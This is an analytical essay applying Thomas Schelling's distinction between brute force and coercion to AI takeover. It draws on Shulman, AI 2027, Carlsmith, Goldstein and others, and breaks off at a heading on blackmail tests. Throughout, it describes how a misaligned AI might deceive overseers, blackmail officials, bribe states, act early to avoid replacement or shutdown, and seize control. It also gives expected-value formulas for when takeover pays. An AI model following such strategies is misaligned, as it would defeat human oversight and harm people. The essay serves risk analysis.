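# Brute force and coercion: Schelling's distinction applied to AI takeover

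## Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion

Brute force and coercion are two ways of getting something from an opponent who would rather keep it. Using brute force means getting or keeping the thing by overcoming the opponent's strength, whatever the opponent chooses. Coercion means getting the opponent to choose to comply by threatening harm that compliance would avoid. For example, a robber uses brute force if he drills through a safe, but coercion if he points a gun at the owner and asks for the combination.

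The distinction in this form comes from Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), an American economist who taught at Yale and Harvard, worked for the RAND Corporation and won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 2005. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he examined how states turn military capabilities into bargaining power. He wrote when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities and neither could count on protecting its own. The distinction opens the first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where most of the examples are wars, sieges and hostage-takings.

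In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, in a way humans cannot reverse. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses "takeover-seeking" to describe AI systems that are actively trying to take over the world, whether or not they succeed. Schelling's distinction separates two ways a takeover could happen. AI systems could use brute force to overpower people who resist, or they could use coercion to make people give in while they are still able to resist.

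### Strength and the power to hurt

Schelling begins by arguing that a country with enough military strength does not need to bargain. It can seize, expel, disarm and confine regardless of what the enemy wants, and how much strength is "enough" depends on how much the enemy has. But armies can also hurt people. Hurting people gains nothing directly, since a burnt village is no use to the soldiers who burnt it. It is useful only if somebody changes their behaviour to make it stop. Schelling calls this capacity the power to hurt, and he regards its use as a form of bargaining, which he describes as "vicious diplomacy, but diplomacy".

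Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but a threat works only on a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. A commander planning to use brute force therefore studies the enemy's strength, while one planning to coerce studies the enemy's wants and fears. Opposing strengths also offset each other, so two armies cannot both overrun each other. Two countries can still devastate each other, because suffering on one side does little or nothing to reduce suffering on the other. Schelling adds that the prospect of retaliation can weaken a threat by making a country less willing to carry it out, though it does not physically prevent the country from doing so.

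Brute force and coercion also differ in timing. Brute force succeeds when someone uses it, whereas a threat succeeds best when nobody has to carry it out, because the victim is yielding to harm that is still to come. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, Biddle (2020) gives the example of captors who kill their hostage and so give the other side a reason to stop conceding. The absence of damage is therefore poor evidence that nobody was coerced. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet Schelling says violence made the Danes submit. Threateners do often hurt people first to show that they mean it, but even then the victim yields because they expect more harm.

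### What brute force cannot get

Brute force works only for aims that need no collaboration from the opponent, such as keeping him out, driving him away or killing him. Almost any other aim requires him to do something.

Schelling illustrates the distinction with an example from unarmed combat. A fighter can disable a man with a stunning blow, but must then drag him to jail. A "come-along" hold threatens pain or injury and gives relief as long as the man complies, so he walks to jail himself, which no blow could make him do.

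Conquerors run into the same limit. In 1847 American troops took Mexico City by force, but the United States wanted territory that the Mexican government had to concede, and it got that concession by holding the capital hostage. Schelling finds a similar sequence in Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian, who fought under a Persian leader in Asia Minor. The Persians first needed military strength to disperse the enemy's soldiers. Their leader then burned the villages and sent prisoners into the hills to warn the inhabitants that they would starve unless they came down and submitted. Schelling calls the military victory only the "price of admission". Brute force is enough for an invader who wants only empty land, but one who wants the inhabitants' labour or their government's signature also needs coercion.

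### What coercion needs

Coercion requires the threatener to know what the victim values and fears, and the victim to understand which behaviour will bring the harm and which will avert it. Schelling compares a bulldozer, which can force its way through traffic regardless of anyone's wishes, with an ordinary driver, who can only threaten a collision. The threat works only if the other driver sees him, wants to avoid injury and has control of his car, so it does not work against an unmanned vehicle.

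The threat must also be credible, meaning that the victim must believe refusal will bring the harm. Credibility takes up much of Schelling's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, because a government that carried out a nuclear threat might well destroy itself. He uses an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a maker of bombs walks safely past the London police with nitroglycerin in his jacket and a hand on the trigger. He is safe because the officers believe he would set it off. Governments find it harder to convince others that they are fanatics, so Schelling recommends that they give up the option of backing down. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind his troops leaves the enemy in little doubt that they will fight.

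Coercion also has a less obvious requirement, assurance, which is the victim's belief that compliance will spare him. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes he won't be shot if he stops. At home, Schelling would hint to one of his children that bad behaviour might make him angry, and another child would point out that "Daddy's mad already". Good behaviour could no longer avert the penalty, so the threat gave the child no reason to behave.

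Finally, coercion requires that the two sides' interests not be completely opposed. Enemies who wanted only each other's misery would just hurt each other. Coercion is possible when the threatener values the victim's pain much less than what the victim could do for him, and when complying would harm the victim less than the pain would.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, boil the target's decision down to two questions: how likely is the threatener to follow through if I resist, and how likely is he to hold back from further demands if I comply? A simple condition, which is this reference's own illustration and not a formula from Schelling or from Cebul and colleagues, puts these together. The target complies when:

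cost of complying < (chance of harm if it refuses − chance of harm if it complies) × harm

Suppose the target would lose 30 by complying and 100 if the threatened harm occurred, and the chance of harm is 0.6 if it refuses and 0.1 if it complies. The expected loss is 60 from refusing and 40 from complying (30 plus an expected 10), so the target complies. If the chance of harm after compliance rises to 0.4, the expected loss from complying becomes 70 and the target refuses, though the threat is as credible as before. Making the threat more credible need not help either. If the chances are 0.9 after refusal and 0.7 after compliance, the expected losses are 90 and 100, so the target still refuses. If the two chances are equal, complying does not reduce the expected harm, so the target has no reason to comply, however great the harm.

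The condition is incomplete. Schelling counts lost prestige and self-respect among the costs of giving in, which are hard to quantify. He also warns against treating a government as one person making a single calculation. He writes that Hitler could not be coerced but that some of Hitler's generals could, though they failed in their plot against him.

Still, some evidence suggests that people reason roughly this way. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues had 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the disputed Diaoyu Islands. The researchers varied China's power and its record of restraint. Respondents found a more powerful China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. They were readier to accept the demand when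 they believed both the threat and the assurance. The effects may differ in size for officials in a real crisis, but their direction is plausible. It means that extra power can raise both chances in the condition at once, so its net effect on compliance is unclear.

Threats by strong states often fail. Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, and that stronger states in general have got what they demanded in only 36 percent of cases. Pauly argues that this is because targets often expect to suffer whatever they do. During the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. He saw no way out of the sanctions, so he defied the demand.

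### Cases that test the distinction

Schelling, following the military historian Lynn Montross, attributes two strategies to Genghis Khan. Early in his career, the Khan killed the people he defeated, reasoning that they could never be friends and that his safety required their deaths. Later he forced captives, including women, children and elderly fathers, to march ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill them first. The early policy was brute force because it removed an obstacle, while the later one was coercion because it relied on the defenders' unwillingness to kill the captives. Schelling describes hostages as the power to hurt in its purest form. The Khan was no gentler or weaker when he adopted the later policy, but he used violence for a different purpose.

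Purpose is an awkward criterion because killings may look the same to onlookers whatever their purpose. On Schelling's account, American soldiers who hunted down Comanches to exterminate them used brute force, while soldiers who raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave used coercion. He admits that real motives mix, and he leaves open which of the two the Germans were attempting at Verdun in 1916.

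A government may jail criminals only to keep them from committing more crimes, and it then measures success by how many it has locked up. If it instead uses jail as a penalty to deter crime, it succeeds when few people have to be jailed. An observer can therefore tell which policy a government is following from what it counts as failure, without direct knowledge of anyone's intentions.

Deciding whether an attack is coercive also requires saying whose choice the attacker is trying to change. For Londoners in 1940, German bombs were pure violence, which might have driven them to panic and flee. Churchill was not going to change his policy for fear of a few casualties, but the raids reduced output by disrupting transport and making people late for work or afraid to go. The same bombs coerced residents and drained the government's strength. Schelling sees this on battlefields as well. Soldiers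 who run from frightening fire have yielded to a threat, while their high command has merely lost some soldiers.

### Nuclear weapons and hurting before winning

For most of history, Schelling argues, an army had to defeat the enemy's troops before it could do its greatest harm to the civilians behind them. In the First World War, the Germans could not harm French civilians in large numbers without first breaking through the Allied lines. Bombers and rockets began to bypass armies in the Second World War, but with conventional explosives they could not hurt Germany or Britain enough to decide the war. Nuclear weapons can devastate a country whose army is still undefeated.

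Schelling accepts that mass killing was possible before nuclear weapons. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he thinks the United States could probably have exterminated its population without them, given time and persistence. In his view, nuclear weapons changed the speed of the killing, who controls the decision, and above all the order of events. A state no longer has to win a war before it can inflict unbearable harm, and winning no longer protects it from suffering the same. The power to hurt therefore no longer depends on military superiority, and a country that would lose any contest of strength may still be able to make a terrible threat.

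Schelling says this holds only if neither side can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, since the victim might then have nothing left to retaliate with. Similarly, two gunfighters can each kill the other, but usually only the slower one dies. A successful disarming strike would again be brute force, directed at the opponent's power to hurt.

### Deterrence and compellence, punishment and denial

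A coercive threat can be meant to stop someone from acting, which is deterrence, or to make someone act, for which Schelling coined the word "compellence". A driver who parks across a road deters others from coming through, since he can wait and leave them to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder task, because he must drive so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

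Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Assurance is harder to give too. A state that deters shows its good faith every day that it does not attack, whereas a state that says "move back a mile" must persuade the target that it will not ask for a second mile. The target also has to submit openly. The Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO had deterred it from invading Western Europe, but it could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

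Threats can also be divided into punishment, which means threatening to hurt the opponent, and denial, which means threatening to make the opponent's plan fail. Biddle gives the example of NATO in the Cold War, which relied on both the threat that a Soviet invasion would fail on the ground and the threat of nuclear retaliation on Soviet territory. Denial can look like brute force, since it relies on the strength to defeat an attack. It counts as coercion when the opponent sees that strength and decides not to attack. If he attacks anyway and the defenders repel him, they are using brute force.

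Biddle observes that coercive campaigns usually contain some brute force, and vice versa. Bombing an airfield destroys it regardless of what the people nearby decide, but the larger purpose may be to signal that more bombing will follow. Even a land invasion that a state intends as brute force is coercive at first, because the other side can concede at any point. If nearly every campaign mixes the two, one may ask how the distinction is useful.

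Schelling acknowledges that brute force and coercion can be mixed. In *The Art of Commitment* he describes defenders who fight partly to block an invader and partly to convince him that conquest is not worth it, and comments that "the language is clumsy but the distinction is valid." He thinks the distinction matters in practice because resistance that cannot stop an invader may still be well worth the effort as a threat, which he credits the Finns with showing in the twentieth century. Retaliation is the extreme case. Killing a hundred million Soviet citizens after a surprise attack would not have stopped the attack, so the threat's whole value lay in what Soviet leaders thought about it beforehand.

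One way to separate brute force from coercion in a mixed campaign is to ask what each action would achieve if the opponent never gave in. In January 1991 the United States and its allies bombed Iraq largely to make Saddam Hussein withdraw his army from Kuwait. If he had never given in, the part of the bombing meant to change his mind would have gained them nothing. The coalition was also ready to invade Kuwait and drive his army out, which did not require his consent.

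## AI takeover by seizure and AI takeover by leverage

We can also sort the ways AI systems might take over by asking what each step would achieve if the opponent never gave in. An AI that commands an army stronger than everyone else's does not need anyone to give in, but an AI running on servers that people could still destroy has to rely on leverage. Leverage is anything the AI can give, withhold or damage that changes what people choose to do.

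Writers on AI risk describe both situations, but apparently none has applied Schelling's distinction to takeover by name, and some don't separate the two. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines coercion as getting something from another "through threats or the use of force", which would cover both drilling the safe and threatening its owner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) groups the two when it says that misaligned AIs might use new weapons to "extort or attack humans". *AI can win a conflict against us* comes closer to the distinction because it ties an AI's strategy to its relative power. A weak AI might obey, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and a far stronger one might try to seize control. But that scale leaves out threats, even though an AI may be able to hurt people badly well before it can defeat them.

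### Shulman's routes to takeover

Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on the risks of advanced AI, discussed both routes in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He does not use the terms brute force and coercion, so the classification is this report's own.

Shulman starts from a world in which many AI systems would take over if they could, and people rely on some of them to police the others. That arrangement fails if the AIs all see an opportunity and act together. The decisive point comes early, when people lose control of the software that monitors and corrects the AIs. People may not notice, because the reports they get are still favorable.

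If the AIs then wait, governments and companies will build the factories, robots and weapons for them, with the AIs' help, and rivalry will make people build faster. A country a year or two ahead can put off building robot armies, but Shulman expects it to take more risks once others catch up. Eventually the military is largely automated and stronger than anything people control directly, and it disobeys an order. Shulman adds that AIs might not need a formal military if they already operate all of industry. Such a takeover is brute force, because the AIs demand nothing and their success does not depend on what anyone chooses.

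An AI might be unable to wait until the robots are built, because it expects a later generation to replace it or fears that people will uncover the plot first. It would have to act while people could still destroy its servers, and would rely on the power to hurt for protection. Shulman argues that an AI able to kill most of the world's people would be in the position of a nuclear superpower. The threat might deter a government from destroying the server farms even after it discovered that its AIs were misbehaving.

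Patel asked whether a government wouldn't rather see most of its population die than lose all power to an AI whose goal was takeover anyway. Shulman replied that the government would be choosing between certain death now and carrying on, perhaps to catch up with the AI or accept its promises. The AI could promise to treat people well, and the promise might be true, but it would be hard to check. He called this a "starting bargaining position" that would not be enough for the AI to take over the world but would hold off many countermeasures.

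Patel's objection is about assurance, since surrender might only postpone the same deaths. Shulman's answer is plausible if officials think the AI might keep its promise, or that they can use the extra time. But the AI would use that time to build infrastructure that can survive without people, and would then have less reason to keep its promise. Successful coercion would therefore give the AI the means to use brute force. A government that understood this would have the strongest reason to refuse at the beginning, when refusing would also be most dangerous.

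Shulman suggests that an AI could visibly reward surrender, perhaps by causing some mass harm and protecting only those who submitted. People would then have some evidence that surrendering would save them, though they would still have to guess how the AI would treat them later. An AI could also threaten leaders one at a time. A president who would risk the country's destruction might still give in if he believed he would personally die that day. Schelling's warning against treating a government as one person applies here, since an AI may need to frighten only a few officials.

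Other forms of leverage involve no threat. States that have fallen behind might give an AI land, workers and server farms in return for technology that lets them catch up. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman answered that some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to verify, and that each government would worry that if it refused the deal, another would take it.

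He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors could not have beaten the whole Aztec empire alone, but their weapons let them win local battles, and peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were locals, and the Spanish later subjugated their allies too. *Precedents for the unprecedented* draws the same analogy with superintelligence and adds that Cortés used calibrated terror. The Spanish thus used brute force against the Aztec state, but they got the army to do it through bargaining and intimidation. An AI that made its allies much stronger would need fewer of them, and it could make them too dangerous to attack while their industry grew.

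Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten an American military with far better technology. Shulman thought those wars showed only that the Americans, who could destroy any fixed position, could not suppress an insurgency under legal and ethical limits. An AI without such limits could watch everyone and immediately punish any rebellion. This would again be coercion, following a military victory as in Xenophon's account.

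### Why an early takeover would need people

These routes suggest a general argument that combines Schelling's point about collaboration with Shulman's account of early and late takeovers. An AI that still depends on human labour, electricity and chips needs people to keep supplying them. Brute force cannot make people collaborate, so an early takeover has to influence their choices. Once AI systems are self-sufficient, meaning they can maintain and expand their hardware without human labour, a takeover no longer has to do this. Each premise is roughly right but needs some qualification.

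An AI can depend on people to different degrees. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, measures an AI's independence as θ, the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps when people get too little to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. At θ = 0 it produces nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing without them. An AI that does not care about people gains a fraction 1 − θ of its output from their cooperation, so it would give up at most that share of resources to keep it. If it could produce 90 percent of its output alone, it would give up at most a tenth of its resources.

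An AI that depends on human labour doesn't depend on every human. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Only people who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere keep leverage over it. An AI might therefore need only one country or a few thousand technicians to cooperate, even if the rest of humanity opposed it.

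Brute force can take things that already exist, but not future work. An AI with enough robots or armed allies could seize a power station or a warehouse of chips, but not next year's chips. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models this difference with a superintelligence that wants zinc produced by people. If it has only one chance to take zinc and people have produced a surplus, it steals it all. People foresee this and produce only enough for themselves. The AI must then pay in advance if it wants more, and it does so if it is patient enough to prefer later delivery to ignoring people altogether.

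People do worse in Thompson's model when they cannot escape and the AI will be around for a long time. The AI can then tax them, leaving just enough for them to go on producing. Suppose stealing everything yields 100 units of zinc this year and 20 in each later year, while taxing yields 50 every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values next year's zinc at least 62.5 percent as much as this year's. Thompson thinks a digital mind with no natural lifespan would probably be that patient. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, in which the AI would keep people healthy enough to work. In Schelling's terms, slavery is coercion rather than brute force, because a slave who works to avoid a beating is still choosing to work. The premise that the AI would work "through people's choices" therefore still holds, but that may not make people any better off.

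### Deception, persuasion and payment

An AI that needs people's collaboration may not need to threaten them. A robber who wants a safe's combination could instead pose as a locksmith, talk the owner into sharing it, or buy it. These methods are neither brute force, since the owner still has to act, nor coercion, since no one is threatening him with harm.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) draws a similar distinction between coercion and manipulation. Coercion leaves the victim able to decide and relies on him rationally choosing the only acceptable option left, whereas manipulation interferes with the decision itself. A deceived government may keep supplying an AI with electricity and chips because, unlike a coerced one, it doesn't know the AI is its enemy.

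That gives deception a large advantage early on. Big server farms are easy to find and attack, which Shulman gives as a reason to expect a takeover to begin in secret. A threat at this stage would reveal the AI's hostility when people were best able to act on it. Even takeover by seizure depends on deception for most of the process, because people build the robot army believing that it will obey them.

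Deception can also fail, and one discovery may ruin a long plan. Shulman does not think propaganda is sure to work either, since people resist persuasion, and he expects an AI to combine methods. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the subject, notes that deception helps with both "soft power", such as charm and persuasion, and "hard power", such as violence and threats. For example, an AI might bluff about how much harm it could do.

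An early takeover therefore has to work through people, but it need not be coercive. An AI has most reason to make open threats if it is running out of time or if people have already discovered its hostility. If it can wait and people still trust it, it may never need to threaten anyone.

### What self-sufficiency changes

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says it is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that unlikely. Cotra also suggests weaker milestones, such as how many people a given number of AIs would need, and whether those people would have to be experts or could just follow the AIs' instructions. These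 may matter more for an early takeover, because it is easier to hire or frighten a small unskilled workforce than to force the whole semiconductor industry to keep running.

Shulman imagines self-sufficiency as a "seed", a compact set of industrial equipment that can make new parts faster than its existing ones wear out. He calls this an extreme technological demand, given the size of today's supply chains. Until an AI had such a seed, killing most people would also destroy much of the workforce that kept it running. This makes an early threat of mass death less credible, though an AI facing shutdown might have little to lose. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a related limit in a model of human and AI populations. In the model, AIs that depend entirely on people for maintenance cannot outlast them, while sufficiently autonomous AIs can keep expanding as the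 human population declines.

AIs could be self-sufficient, however, without being stronger than humans. A hidden facility might be able to repair and copy itself but not withstand an attack by an air force. In another post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage at which every country relies on a fully automated military and taking over would be trivial for AI systems, and she places it well past bare self-sufficiency. AIs might also control the world's weapons before they are self-sufficient, while they still need miners and electricians. Like Schelling's conqueror who wants the inhabitants' labour, they could then win by brute force but would have to rule by coercion or payment.

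It is also unclear how dangerous independence would be by itself. Thompson says that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people, though it might harm them as a side effect of its projects. Mohseni accepts that an AI could leave people alone if they had nothing it could use. But an AI with open-ended goals would want people's land, energy and materials, and it would no longer lose anything by depriving people of them. Independence removes a reason to keep people working, but whether the AI then uses force depends on its goals.

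### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the version that ends in takeover, researchers find signs that the company's AI, Agent-4, is working against them, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

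In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup by the end of 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". Instead, it gives officials excellent advice, trades favours and lobbies for more autonomy. The closest it comes to coercion is blackmail, which it may use against a stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure of not being caught. The scenario does not rely on irresistible persuasion. According to AI 2027, the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

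Human labour matters most in 2028. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both countries set up special economic zones, where displaced workers build factories for very high pay and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones would take about a year to double in size if they were cut off from the human economy, and trade makes them grow faster.

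In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor that serves them both, and present the deal to people as a peace treaty. By then people know that the AIs could overpower them, and only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. The new AI does not kill people until mid-2030, when it finds them in the way of its expansion.

The AIs shift from leverage to seizure in 2029, when they are strong enough to win and need little human labour, but they do not use brute force until 2030. There is no stage of open coercion in between. Even in the last months, the AI asks for permission to expand into areas where people live, and gets it. AI 2027 also describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. On that timeline, people lose control through deception, persuasion and payment more than a year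 before the AIs could take it by force.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence that events would go this way, and it compares its task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the final attack would succeed. He argues that a world able to cure cancer and ageing by 2029 would also have far better protection against infections and poisons. The objection is a good one if people control those defences, but they may not, because AIs design nearly everything by then in the scenario. If people did control them, the AI would be less sure of winning by force and would have more reason to keep bargaining or deceiving.

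### How the odds affect the choice

Agent-5 decides against a coup in 2027 because it might fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this kind of choice in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where an AI compares its favourite takeover plan with its best alternative that involves no takeover. Its decision depends on how satisfied it would be with that alternative, how much it wants what a takeover would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, how likely the takeover is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million with a 50 percent chance of success. She must weigh how much she likes her job, whether she minds lying and stealing, what the money is worth to someone on the run, and what happens if the police catch her.

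Carlsmith gives no formula, but a rough version is that an AI attempts a takeover when:

chance of success × (value of success − dislike of the path) + chance of failure × value of failure > value of the best alternative

Suppose an AI values successful takeover at 100, failure at 0 and not attempting takeover at 40, and has no objection to the means. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. Carlsmith points out that an AI might have to wreck the world to take it over, which would make success less attractive. If seizure by force would reduce the value of success to 50, the AI would need a better than 80 percent chance. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that violent takeover has drawbacks that worried readers tend to overlook. Leverage may leave more of the world intact, but an AI that takes power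 with the help of others may have to share it with them.

Whether an AI does better to threaten now or wait until it can use force depends partly on how likely people are to discover or replace it in the meantime. Suppose the AI values a takeover at 100 and failure at 0. Threatening now would give it a 50 percent chance of taking over, which is worth 50. If it waited, it might reach a point where it had a 95 percent chance of taking over by force without much damage. With a 70 percent chance of reaching that point before being discovered or replaced, waiting is worth 66.5, so it does better to wait. With a 40 percent chance, waiting is worth 38, so it does better to threaten now.

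Classic arguments about AI risk, Carlsmith says, usually assume an AI that could take over very easily in many ways. Such an AI could ignore the consequences of failure and choose whichever path it disliked least, so it would have little need of threats. Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligent AI might have this advantage if progress were very fast, but he considers this far from obvious. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitoring. In the example, better monitoring that only made it harder to wait undetected would lead the AI to favor early threats over seizure. People would also have to reduce those threats' chance of success to below 40 percent before the AI's best option was not to attempt a takeover at all.

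## When threats between AI systems and humans could work

Even an AI that could defeat humanity might prefer to make a deal, because wars destroy things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model of war to ask how likely such deals would be. He considers AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, that can reason strategically, and that are about as powerful as humanity. He cites Schelling mainly on how wars stay limited, but his model also includes brute force, in the war itself, and coercion, since the threat of war shapes what each side can get in a bargain.

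### What each side could get by fighting

Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war does not destroy. If p is the AI's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war would destroy, the AI expects p(1 − d) from fighting and humanity expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides do better with a deal if the AI's share is between:

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

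The upper limit on the AI's share is what remains after humanity gets as much as it would expect from war. (Goldstein's paper misprints this limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is humanity's expected share.) If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. Any AI share between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both sides than fighting.

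The gap between the two limits always equals d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The power to hurt therefore has value even for a side that is certain to lose. If the AI were certain to win, humans would get nothing by strength alone. But if they could destroy 20 percent of the resources while losing, the AI would expect 0.8 from war and could concede up to 0.2 to avoid it.

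If the AI could win while losing almost nothing, it would have almost no reason to make a deal. Goldstein therefore excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than humanity from his analysis, and notes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people stepping on anthills. His analysis applies better to an AI that acts early, while people can still seriously damage it, than to one that already commands the world's armies.

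### Why a bargain could fail

The two sides may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of what they are dividing, the AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, and humans put the AI's chance at 0.4. The AI will then want at least 0.56 of the total and humans at least 0.48, which add up to more than there is to divide. At this level of destruction, optimism on both sides rules out a deal only when their estimates of the AI's chance differ by more than 25 percentage points.

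Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are likely to disagree widely about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of winning, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons might be useless against AIs, which may have other weaknesses that people have not found. Goldstein recognises that this shows only that the odds are hard to estimate, and that both sides might be uncertain in the same way. But he adds that they may analyse evidence differently, that either may bluff, and that officials who expect AIs to remain docile may see no need to bargain. If an AI had hidden its abilities to avoid detection, officials would not make concessions to it, because they would never have seen what it could do.

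Even if both sides agree on the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. If the AI's chance of winning later rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its expected value from war rises from 0.4 to 0.72, so it will no longer accept an even split. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight while their chances are still good. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming a stronger opponent.

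The AI could offer humans more at the beginning to make up for later losses, but this might not be enough. Suppose the resources are worth 1 a year for ten years, and the AI's chance of winning a war is 0.5 in the first year and 0.9 afterwards. A war now would settle who gets the resources for all ten years but destroy a fifth of each year's resources, so humans expect 4 from fighting. Under a deal, they could get at most all of the resources in the first year and 0.28 in each of the other nine, or 3.52 altogether, so they would do better to fight. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually. If so, sudden jumps in AI capabilities would be especially dangerous.

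Sometimes the bargain itself would shift power between the two sides. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, as do humans who let an AI improve itself. Neither side can easily compromise, since even a limited concession changes what the other can demand next.

Fear of attack can also start a fight that neither side wants. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Each side does best to stay peaceful if it expects peace and to attack if it expects an attack. An AI that is sure it will be shut down may therefore fight immediately. The threat of shutdown deters it only if it believes that good behaviour would save it. Developers may find it hard to assure an AI of this, because they also replace models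 that have done nothing wrong.

### Whether humans can coerce an AI

Threats could work against an AI with goals because, unlike the unmanned vehicle in Schelling's traffic example, it has something to lose. Anything that makes its goals harder to achieve leaves it worse off, whether or not it can feel pain.

But an AI may not care about the things a person would. Shulman told Patel that training constantly creates and destroys individual copies of a model, so AIs probably develop goals that give little weight to any one copy's survival. AIs seeking a takeover might accept a war that destroyed most of them, as long as some copies survived with the equipment to rebuild. Patel compared them to worker ants that die to save their queen. Mutually assured destruction might therefore do little to deter them.

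Until the AIs have that equipment, though, destroying the industry that supports them would destroy their chance of getting what they want. Human threats would therefore be strongest if they targeted the computers and electricity that every copy needs. For an AI that cares only about its goal, punishment and denial would be much the same, since hurting it means making its plans fail.

Disunited AIs would be easier to deter. Shulman says a faction that fought a ruinous war would lose ground to rivals that stayed out, just as a lion that fights one neighbour may die and leave the territory to others.

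Humans and AIs may also have no equivalent things to threaten. Goldstein notes that human armies have some reason to spare enemy civilians because their own civilians are at risk, whereas AIs may have no civilians to hold hostage. AI data centres may be in human cities, where an attack could kill many people, so a threat to attack them would be less credible. He suggests adapting an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard by publishing a list in advance that might match each human city with a particular cluster of AI computers to be attacked in return. The list could make a threat clearer, but it would deter an AI only if the AI valued the cluster enough.

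### When a superintelligence would gain from sparing people

Thompson is more optimistic that humans could influence a superintelligence, even one that places no value on human welfare. In the simplest version of his model, the AI can buy zinc or steal it, and humans can respond to theft by taking the zinc back and imposing fines, limiting the AI's computing power or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy the zinc than be punished. It therefore buys the zinc if it expects humans to punish theft, which they will do only if punishing the AI leaves them better off than accepting the theft.

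For example, suppose people would lose services worth 30 if they switched off the AI. They would do it to stop a theft worth 40, but not one worth 10. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time, and it could steal more as people came to depend on its services. Humans would need sanctions that they could use repeatedly without losing much themselves.

Thompson considers an AI too strong to punish. If people can move to the territory of a rival superintelligence that takes less, the first AI has a reason to take only part of what they produce. If it is patient, it will leave them enough to make them stay. This protection fails if people cannot move or if the AIs collude, as they do in *AI 2027*. Even then, the AI might tax people or pay them in advance, for the reasons given earlier. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who have no credible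 sanctions and no way to leave.

All this assumes that human work remains worth more to the AI than the resources people consume. Thompson defends the assumption by arguing that even an AI better than people at making zinc would have more valuable uses for its computing power. But Mohseni reports that if energy can be turned into more computing, the AI may gain by starving people and using the energy to make more AI. Computing power would then no longer be scarce in the way Thompson's argument requires, and a patient AI could have reason to replace people sooner.

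### Anthropic's blackmail and lethal-action tests

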